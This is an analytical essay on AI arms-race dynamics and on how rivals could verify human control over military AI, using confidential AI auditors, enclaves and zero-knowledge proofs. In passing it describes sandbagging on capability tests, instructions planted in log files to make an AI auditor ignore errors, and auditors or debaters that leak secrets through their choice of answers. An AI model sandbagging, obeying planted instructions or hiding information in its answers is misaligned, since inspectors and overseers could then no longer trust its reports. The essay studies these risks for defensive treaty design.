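Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower then has a probability of about s − Δ of succeeding, for a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a probability s of getting 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s − Δ equals (1 − e)s, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to complete safety. Between bitter enemies, with e equal to 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

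A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. It cuts corners if it is weak, but a strong team expects to win anyway and takes more care. A reckless winner is then likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also become reckless if they are close. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
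|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

So publicity increases the danger in the first case and reduces it in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. Ignorance is safest in both cases, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has little reason to think cutting corners will decide the race.

In the model, the better score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. In its version, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20.

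They found that public information has two effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a great deal, which makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge. In their main example, with strong enmity, private knowledge becomes safer when m is about 6. An honest report of capabilities would therefore be most dangerous late in a race, when both sides know what they have to build and a small lead may decide who wins.

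Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own arsenal, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of what the Soviet Union could do. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but it became a priority after Sputnik, and the first American satellite went up four months later.

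The missile case only weakly supports the idea that better information would have prevented the race. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, yet the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A forecast that might have kept a programme from starting may do little to stop it once it has a budget and staff.

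Good forecasts could also make a race more decisive. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb rose sharply. Even an honest AI forecaster might have the same effect today if it could predict which research would pay off.

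### A danger to everyone and a victory for one side

Learning about a shared danger affects rivals differently from learning about each other's strength. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the only stable strategy is to wait for safety research to catch up. At levels in between, either racing or waiting can be stable.

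Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms develop at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. The model's formulas imply that the firms do better pacing together than racing only if racing carries a risk equivalent to about 10 per cent a year. An honest forecaster who put the risk at 3 per cent would give them no commercial reason to slow down. The threshold would be lower if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, which the model leaves out.

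In the middle range, either forecast, "both will race" or "both will hold back", can come true if both firms believe it. The forecaster then has no single right answer to report, and it would be doing part of a mediator's job by choosing which one to announce.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but in their older model each team sets its safety level once and cannot respond to its rivals. Openness about capabilities is more promising when rivals can respond to what they see.

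Now suppose the forecaster says, equally truthfully, that navy A will win with probability 0.9. B might concede and accept worse terms. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races for risky technology, a side that is behind does hold off from using the technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a preregistered study of how people choose between safe and unsafe development, suggests that being behind makes people more likely to choose unsafe development. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that some leaders would risk human extinction if the alternative were defeat. The forecast might also encourage A to finish the race before B could respond.

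A forecast of shared disaster may not restrain a government that considers defeat just as bad, since it has nothing more to lose by racing. For other rivals, it might help to ask a shared forecaster only about the common danger, not about who is ahead. Each government could still privately ask its own system who is ahead.

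## What an inspector would check to confirm that humans remain in control

Two rivals who accept the same warning may promise each other to keep humans in control, but each then has to find out whether the other is doing so. The United States and China have already made such promises, but none is precise enough for an inspector to check.

### What the United States and China have promised

The first promise dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's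 official summary included a similar statement.

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*). The American account includes the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

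In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) reports that China's account of the leaders' meeting also included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". She calls the September agreement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She does not regard it as arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of verification or enforcement.

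The channel depends on each government reporting its own accidents, and the precedent from public health is discouraging. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have not consistently shared information during major health emergencies, despite the World Health Organization's regulations.

The broadest promise is also the least documented. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

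China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is a proposal rather than a record of an agreement, and the account doesn't mention military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

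Bessent's two versions differ greatly. If people must take part in any military decision, an officer has to consider every target. If they must take part only in launching a major operation, an admiral could approve it in the morning and let software choose targets until evening. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who only receives a notification is arguably involved.

An inspector would need a rule about something observable, for example that an officer sees the sensor data for each target, has ten minutes to study it, and can stop the weapon. But even a rule that an inspector can check perfectly may miss its purpose, because the officer could spend the ten minutes on something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same point about technical limits on AI models in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

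### Computing power, capability and who decides

A government that promises restraint in its use of AI could be making any of these claims:

- **How much computing power it uses.** For example, it has not secretly trained a model larger than the agreement allows.
- **What its systems are able to do.** For example, its model cannot plan a cyberattack without help.
- **Who actually decides.** For example, officers still review every target.

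Most of the detailed work on verification concerns the first claim. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence:

1. Security features inside AI chips keep traces of what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network intercept the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared.
3. Sensors such as power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.
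4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

The last three layers could start soonest because they need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

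Harack and colleagues explain how inspectors could use such evidence to judge secret work. As a data centre runs, it produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie it to the data and code it used without revealing them. The owner later supplies the data and code to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there confirm that the data and code match the strings, test whether they comply with the rules, and release only the result. The next section discusses how to keep everything else secret.

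They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take years and be hard to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

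Computing power gets this attention because chips are physical objects, which inspectors can control more easily than data or algorithms. The same methods help somewhat with the second claim, because an inspector who knows which model a data centre ran can test that model. Baker and colleagues include checking test results in their framework. But a model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, and Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems. They also advise governments to keep parts of their tests secret, so that developers can't prepare a model to pass them.

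Neither kind of evidence shows whether a person or the software decides to fire. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that smaller activities stay private. The software that aims a ship's guns could run on far fewer chips. A navy could also train that software in a fully monitored data centre, obey every limit on computing power, and then let it fire without human approval. Testing what the software can do wouldn't expose this either, since software good enough to advise an officer on every target may also be good enough to replace her.

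Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about weapons than about data centres. They rate the verifiability of regulation on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort.

### Why it is so hard to see who decides

An autonomous ship and a supervised one may have the same guns, computers and software, and differ only in a setting that makes the software wait for an officer's approval. An inspector who finds that setting turned on has little evidence that it will stay on, because the navy can change it across the whole fleet in minutes. An agreement could hardly ban software changes between inspections, because the navy would have legitimate reasons to make them often, such as fixing security flaws.

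Constant monitoring would catch a change of setting, but it would require a device inside the weapon system that the rival had at least helped to design. Harack and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its arsenal, the Pakistani government feared that the technology might let Washington stop it from using its weapons, and nobody found a way to settle that doubt. A navy would have the same fear about a monitor that could detect, and perhaps block, every order to fire.

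Even if the software always waits for approval, the officer may approve everything. The log then shows a name, a time and a decision, just as it would after a careful review. This can happen out of habit, and the government may believe it is keeping its promise.

AI can also shape a decision before it reaches a person. Suppose software classifies radar signals and shows a president only those it labels as an incoming missile. The president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement requires, but cannot see what the software left out. An inspector who checked only who gave the order would miss the software's influence.

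### What evidence an inspector could use

An inspector needs evidence that officers have the information, time and power that human control requires.

The easiest thing to check is whether officers had enough time to review each decision. If a ship has six officers on watch and a proper review takes ten minutes, they can complete 36 reviews an hour. If the decision log shows 400 approvals in an hour, most of them cannot have been properly reviewed. The navy could fake plausible review times by making the software hold each approval for ten minutes, but it would still need enough officers to account for the approvals. An inspector can check how many officers there were against duty rosters, payrolls and the number of bunks on the ship, which are harder to fake than timestamps.

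To judge whether officers have enough information, an inspector needs to know what was on the screen when they decided. A log of only the software's recommendation and the officer's answer is of little use. If the log also includes the underlying sensor data, the inspector can show the same case to an independent officer and see whether that officer would have had grounds to object.

The refusal rate is some evidence that officers use their power to say no. If 2 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong, 5,000 recommendations will contain about 100 errors, and officers who refuse none are not reviewing properly. The evidence gets weaker as the software improves. If one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong, careful officers will often find nothing to refuse in 5,000. A navy could also tell its officers to refuse 2 per cent at random, so the inspector has to check whether officers refused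 the bad recommendations.

An unannounced drill can test whether officers really review the targets they approve. The inspector feeds in false targets, such as a hospital ship that the software labels as a warship, while a separate safeguard keeps the guns from firing. If officers who review their targets have an 80 per cent chance of catching each false one, they would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. A crew that approves all five is therefore almost certainly not reviewing them. The inspector can also check whether the software still tries to fire after an officer says no.

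The drill has to be a surprise, because with a day's notice the navy could bring in its best officers and switch the software to supervised mode. But few navies would let a rival's inspector feed false targets into a warship's weapons system without warning, least of all in a crisis, when an inspection would be most valuable.

For nuclear weapons, drills and written procedures may be almost the only evidence. Unlike a navy with records from reviewing thousands of possible targets, a government that never uses its nuclear weapons has no record of a decision to use them.

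Baker and colleagues propose methods for data centres that rely on people, and these may suit this third claim better than the technical ones. An officer knows if her commander has told her to approve everything, even if the log looks perfect. But the inspector still has to persuade her to talk, and she may face prison if she does.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose an inspector picks decisions from the log at random and investigates each one thoroughly. If a fraction f of the logged decisions lacked real review, the chance that the inspector finds none of them in n checks is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1 per cent and the inspector makes 299 checks, this chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, which leaves a chance of just over 95 per cent of finding at least one.

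| Share of logged decisions without real review | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

A rival can learn a good deal about a fleet that makes a million decisions a year by checking a few hundred log entries at random. The precision of the sample hardly depends on the length of the log, as long as the log is much longer than the sample. An AI inspector could read every entry and keep the random checks for slower work, such as replaying the sensor data or interviewing the officer.

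The calculation is correct only if the inspector recognises every violation they see. The inspector needs 598 checks instead of 299 if a careless approval looks genuine half the time, and no number of checks is enough if it always does.

Random checks are also a poor way to find a rare but disastrous decision. In a log of 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 299 has only a 3 per cent chance of including any particular one, such as a strike that could start a war. An inspector should check every decision of that importance and sample the rest. The rivals would first have to agree on which decisions those are, and the phrase "major military operation" does not specify them.

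### When an alarm is false

Inspectors also make the opposite mistake. A clock fault can make a careful review look as if it took two seconds, and a tired officer can fail a drill on a ship that normally follows the rules. Suppose that 10 per cent of parties cheat, that an inspection raises the alarm for 90 per cent of the cheats, and that it also raises the alarm for 5 per cent of the parties that comply. Out of 1,000 parties, the results would be:

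| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Complying | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 45 are false, so one in three involves a party that kept its promise. A clean report is much more reliable, because only 10 of the 865 parties without an alarm are cheating. False alarms are common mainly because most parties comply. If only 1 per cent of parties cheated, about 85 per cent of alarms would be false.

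Frequent inspections make a false alarm more likely over time. If the errors are independent, a navy that always complies but faces monthly inspections has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A false accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, depending on how the rivals have decided to respond to violations.

Inspecting every party that failed the first inspection a second time would reduce false accusations. If the two inspections' errors were independent, fewer than 3 per cent of the parties that failed both would be innocent, although the two together would catch only 81 per cent of the cheats. But if a faulty clock caused a party to fail the first inspection, checking the same log again would repeat the mistake. The second inspection should therefore use different evidence, such as interviews or a drill.

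Two governments may also draw different conclusions from the same alarm, even if both trust the inspector completely, agree on its error rates and reason correctly. If one thought beforehand that there was a 50 per cent chance its rival was cheating, it should now be about 95 per cent sure, while one that had put the chance at 1 per cent should now put it at only 15 per cent. They may therefore disagree about whether to accuse anyone.

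Harack and colleagues ask whether automated checks are enough or whether people should step in when the signals are ambiguous. For an agreement meant to keep humans in control, it seems sensible to let the AI inspector raise the alarm but leave any accusation to people who have looked at the other evidence.

### Decisions that never reach the log

All of these calculations assume that the log is complete. Suppose that a navy makes 10,000 firing decisions in a year. Officers properly review 9,000 of them, and the software makes the other 1,000 alone. If the navy logs only the reviewed decisions, random checks of the log will never find the others. Even an inspector who read all 9,000 entries would honestly report no violations.

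Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Harack and colleagues make a similar distinction for knowledge that states agree to share, and they suggest two ways to test whether a state's record is complete. The state can show that the record covers every place where the relevant information could arise, or it can supply several kinds of evidence that would be hard to falsify together. They concede that in some fields it may be impossible to prove that nobody has withheld anything important.

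The navy's inspector could compare the log with the number of missiles in store. If 1,000 missiles have gone but the log accounts for only 900, then 100 are unaccounted for. This check works for decisions that leave a physical trace, but a decision to label a ship as hostile, or to ignore a warning, may leave no trace outside the navy's own computers.

A hidden data centre is easier to find than a second copy of a ship's targeting software, because thousands of chips need buildings and electricity. Intelligence agencies can search for these facilities with the help of satellite images. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check both that declared work follows the rules and that no undeclared work is taking place, including in hidden data centres.

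Even an honest inspector's findings are only as reliable as the evidence it sees, and the navy largely decides what it sees. "Officers reviewed every decision in the log" is a much weaker claim than "officers review every decision". The inspector should therefore state which claim it is making, which records it saw, and how it checked for missing ones.

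## How an AI inspector could report without revealing secrets

The more of a navy's records an inspector reads, the harder it is for the navy to hide decisions that software made alone. But those records also show the range of the ships' radar, how the software ranks targets and how many missiles are left, so even a navy that has kept every promise may refuse to let a rival's inspector read them.

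In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) say that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because it is hard for monitoring to reveal enough to catch a cheat without revealing so much that it helps the rival win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting its rival look around.

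Their clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War. They find that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

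### How much an inspection may reveal

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In the naval case, suppose that A has promised to keep its officers in place and B inspects A. In any year, A could try to switch secretly to automatic fire. Let λ be the chance that the attempt succeeds and τ the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A has no reason to cheat under the inspectors' eyes if

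δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what a deal saves the two navies together, G is how much better off A would be after a successful switch than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ is a little below 1 because both sides care less about later years. The left side is what A risks losing, and the right side is what it can hope to gain.

The proof in Coe and Vaynman's appendix adds a second condition for a deal with inspections. The inspecting side, B, keeps to the deal only if it gets at least as much as it could by racing, using what it has learned from the inspections. The rest of the deal's benefits go to the inspected side, A, and they must be worth more to A than expelling the inspectors and cheating openly.

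An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose the disputed sea is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total when δ is 0.9. Without a deal the navies race, which leaves B with 6 and A with 3 and wastes 1. A successful switch would give A 8, but each attempt lowers A's payoff by 0.2 and works only 10 per cent of the time. If inspections reveal nothing except cheating, the deal holds as long as they catch about 20 per cent of unfinished attempts. If they also reveal enough to B to shift 0.5 of the value of a race from A to B, they have to catch about 25 per cent. If they raise B's value from racing above roughly 6.7, no deal is possible even when detection is certain.

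In this example, a mediocre inspector that reveals few secrets is more useful than a perfect one that reveals many. An AI inspector could therefore help by revealing less than a human inspector would, even if it caught no more cheating.

How severe the trade-off is depends on two features of the technology, according to work by Vaynman and Volpe cited in *The Manhattan Trap*. Inspectors have to look more closely when permitted and forbidden uses look alike, and a close look reveals more when the technology is part of many other activities. Fire-control software has both features, since a supervised ship and an autonomous one may run the same program, and that program is connected to the rest of the ship's systems.

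### An inspector that can forget

A human inspector who happens to see a weakness can promise not to report it, but she can't make herself forget it. An AI inspector could read every record, return one word, and then be erased. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that both sides can examine every byte of a computer program in advance to confirm that it will keep and send only what the job requires. They can confirm less about an inspector built on a large language model. Both sides can check that they are looking at the same model, but nobody can tell from its billions of numbers how it will answer every question. Whether rivals could trust such a model to be honest is a separate problem.

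Erasing the inspector's memory would solve the problem in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of the army with a weak point, because the inspector could report the army's strength and forget the weak point.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar difficulty in selling information. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it has no reason to pay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates this with an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to defect and sell the KGB a list of American spies. The KGB won't pay for names it hasn't checked, but if the agent shows it the names first, it won't pay at all.

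Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill for a buyer who reads the list and decides not to buy. It would make him forget the names but remember taking the pill. A buyer could do something similar by sending an AI agent to read the list and having the agent erased if there is no sale. The seller has to believe that no copy survives, so Schlegel and Sun would run the agent in a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a program even from the computer's owner. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an inventor who fears that an investor will steal the invention. In its model, enclaves and AI agents can reduce this danger and sometimes remove it.

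Inspection is harder than a sale in one respect, because an inspector must report an answer, while a buyer who declines can leave with no information. The rival will remember that answer permanently, so designers can only decide how much it reveals.

### Three designs for a confidential auditor

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) describes the most general design. It starts with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a model, the exact instructions to give it, and the inputs and outputs to allow. Each then enters a number, and the only possible outputs are "first" and "second". Two navies could use the same method to find out which of them gives its officers longer to review a target.

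For this to be safe, the model must keep no memory of what it sees, the system it runs on must control every channel in and out, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagined an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. Both sides X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to wipe its memory. They thought existing technology could only partly meet these requirements. For example, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that a model retains nothing, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on.

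Forethought sketches an auditor that would report much more. It would ask for anything important that seems to be missing from the data. Its report to both sides would answer the agreed questions and state how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. The operator would then delete the data. But a written report can reveal far more secret information than a single word can. Forethought considers the really useful versions technically difficult and suggests starting with legal audits, company accounts and supply chains.

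In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built and tested a prototype with three AI agents. The verifier works for the side that wants to know something, the prover works for the side that owns the data, and the auditor sits between them in an enclave. The verifier breaks a broad question into many narrow ones. The auditor reads the files and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", but never gives the verifier its reasons.

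Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer-science papers with published code, treating the code as if it were secret. When the verifier had the right paper, it concluded that 18 of the 21 programs did what their papers described, two did so partly and one did not. Rowstron checked its verdicts on the other three, and they seemed correct. The verifier also compared each program with a wrong paper chosen at random and concluded that none of the 21 programs matched.

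The system was less consistent on questions that needed more judgement. Three of the five questions were only about the code, including whether it seemed complete and whether it was good enough for real use. Swapping the paper shouldn't have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks most of these were borderline cases. A second AI tool with full access to the code disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 original answers, all on these three questions. Both used the same underlying model, so they may also have shared mistakes that the comparison could not reveal.

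One disagreement between the auditor and the second tool shows a drawback of an auditor that remembers nothing between questions. The auditor first found that a program did not implement its paper, but later accepted the same program as complete. The second tool found that the program's source files contained no working code.

The question "Did an officer really review this target?" is more like the three inconsistent questions than like the first two. If a treaty depended on the answer, the rivals would want the auditor to judge the same case several times and report how often its answer changed.

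Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model, which is quick by the standards of arms control. The security falls short of what a treaty would need, because Rowstron only simulated the enclave and the auditor sent what it read to a commercial model outside it. A small open model could run inside the enclave instead, but Rowstron expects it to reason less well.

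Companies that have tried real enclaves have also had to compromise. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, examined a Google model in Google's own enclave service. Some of the code remained secret, and Google's services both signed and checked the evidence of what had run. The enclave added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and people reviewing code.

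### One question from agreement to answer

Suppose that B wants to know whether A's officers saw the sensor data before each of last month's firing decisions. Under a protocol like Rowstron's, the question would pass through these steps:

1. **The navies agree on the question and the permitted answers.** In the prototype the verifier chooses its own questions, but Rowstron suggests letting the prover approve each one. Both sides have to trust that "saw the sensor data" means the same thing to the other, and A has to be sure that the question isn't a disguised search for something else.
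2. **A fixes its records.** A's computer calculates a short fingerprint of every file and signs the list. A can't alter a file afterwards without changing its fingerprint. B still has to trust that the files were genuine and complete to begin with.
3. **The enclave identifies itself.** The chip produces an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which program is running on which hardware. Both navies compare it with the program they approved. They have to trust the chip's maker, the secrecy of the chip's signing key, and their own search for hidden flaws in the program.
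4. **The auditor reads the files.** It asks A's computer for each file it needs and checks the fingerprint. Both computers add every request and reply to a running record that neither can change alone. B has to trust the model's judgement here, and its ability to ignore instructions that A may have planted in the files.
5. **A filter checks the answer.** It lets through only the four permitted words. A has to trust that nothing escapes by another route, such as the time the auditor takes. Rowstron suggests always waiting a fixed time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this in.
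6. **Both sides sign.** A sees the answer and signs to confirm what it showed the auditor. The auditor adds its own signature and sends B the certificate. B has to trust A not to block an unwelcome answer by refusing to sign, although a refusal would itself be suspicious.
7. **The operator erases the auditor.** A has to trust that no copy of its records survives.

Planted instructions are the hardest of these problems for a treaty. A could hide a line in a log file that tells the auditor to ignore errors, and Rowstron concedes that this might work. As a safeguard, the running record would contain signed proof of the trick. But the auditor encrypts its detailed log so that only A can open it. A court could order a company to open such a log, but B has no court that could order A to do so. B could ask the auditor to search for planted instructions, though the auditor is the system A was trying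 to fool.

Whoever houses the machine has the best chance to attack it. A can tamper with the chip to forge a good result if the enclave is in A's building, while B can try to steal the records if it is in B's. Harack considers commercial enclaves good enough to start auditing ordinary AI products, and points to a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party kept its data private. He would not rely on today's enclaves to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators or treaty inspectors can depend on it.

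Someone who breaks into the enclave could do more damage than a dishonest human inspector, because the intruder gets everything the AI auditor has read, while the inspector takes home only what she saw that day. The auditor should therefore receive only the records it needs to answer the question, even though it could read them all.

To avoid relying on any one chip, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring computers it trusts and that both sets run the same calculation. If one side's machine gives a false result, the two results won't match. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that the machines would release their findings only in a format agreed beforehand, with people guarding the site. The design is meant for checking what a data centre computed. Rivals could probably check an AI auditor's work the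 same way, but comparing results wouldn't reveal the model's own mistakes, because both machines would repeat them.

### What a mathematical proof could replace

Some questions can be answered without trusting an auditor's judgement. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a precisely defined statement is true without revealing why it is true. For example, A could publish a fingerprint of its decision log and then prove to B that every approval in the log came at least ten minutes after the software's recommendation. B would learn nothing else about the log.

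Researchers can already apply such proofs to AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems for proving that a particular model produced a particular output, that each step of a training run used the declared data, or that the developer added a declared amount of noise to protect privacy. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the method could extend to the largest training runs. Developers now report their own use of computing power for these runs.

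A computer must be able to check the statement by calculation, which it can't do for "the officer considered the evidence properly". *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives two similar cases. Checking an AI's assessment of whether an employee is fit for work takes a doctor's judgement, and checking the claimed properties of a new drug takes a laboratory test. A proof about A's log also doesn't show whether the times in the log are real.

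| | What it can check | What the rivals have to trust | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspector | Almost anything she can see | Her loyalty and discretion | Whatever she remembers |
| AI auditor in an enclave | Records that need interpretation | The model, the program around it and the chip | The permitted answers, or everything if the enclave fails |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact statement about fixed data | The mathematics and the software that applies it | That the statement is true |

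Rivals could combine these methods. If proofs covered review times and the number of officers on duty, the AI auditor would need to see only the cases that call for judgement.

### How a few bits can do a lot of damage

Rowstron caps the number of questions to limit what a hostile verifier can learn. An answer with four possible values carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a program. Forty questions may also be too few for a proper audit, since seven of the 21 audits with the right paper took more.

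Eighty bits is still a lot for a navy to reveal. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, and each yes-or-no answer can halve the area that remains. After 29 well-chosen answers, B could place one of A's submarines within a single square kilometre. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the general point that limiting how much information escapes does not limit the harm it can do, because the parties can use a tiny channel for the few facts that matter most. The 80-bit limit also covers only one session, and a treaty might require one every month.

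A and B could reduce this risk by writing the allowed questions into the treaty, so that nobody could ask about submarines. But a model with a hidden flaw might still pass on a secret by choosing between "unsure" and "error". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a related danger in debates between AI systems. If several arguments would win equally well, a debater can choose the one that tells the judge most about some other, hidden fact. An auditor that wrote the kind of reports Forethought describes would have many more such choices.

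Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better AI could make the problem worse. His main example is an agreement to declare large training runs. A series of simple reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power consumption. It can also store them until it has a better AI system to analyse them. The monitored state therefore has to plan for what its rival might work out years later.

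According to Daley, this leads to a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what it hands over. Its rival is then less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter verification. This requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Daley points out that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

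Strictly limiting the inspector's answers would weaken one part of this loop. However good future AI becomes, it can't extract more than one bit from a yes-or-no answer, although it may combine that bit with other evidence. Daley's argument is therefore stronger for detailed logs and power readings than for a short list of fixed questions. But a short list also leaves more doubt, and a worried rival will ask for more questions.

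Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He would test for leaks by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. He cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state.

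*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a system that does part of this job. Before the system sends any of a user's data out of its enclave, it must record what it is sending and to whom in a ledger in a second enclave, then wait for the ledger to confirm the entry. In a treaty, A could read the ledger to see exactly what B had received. A would have to check every copy of the auditor, because another copy might be able to decrypt the same records.

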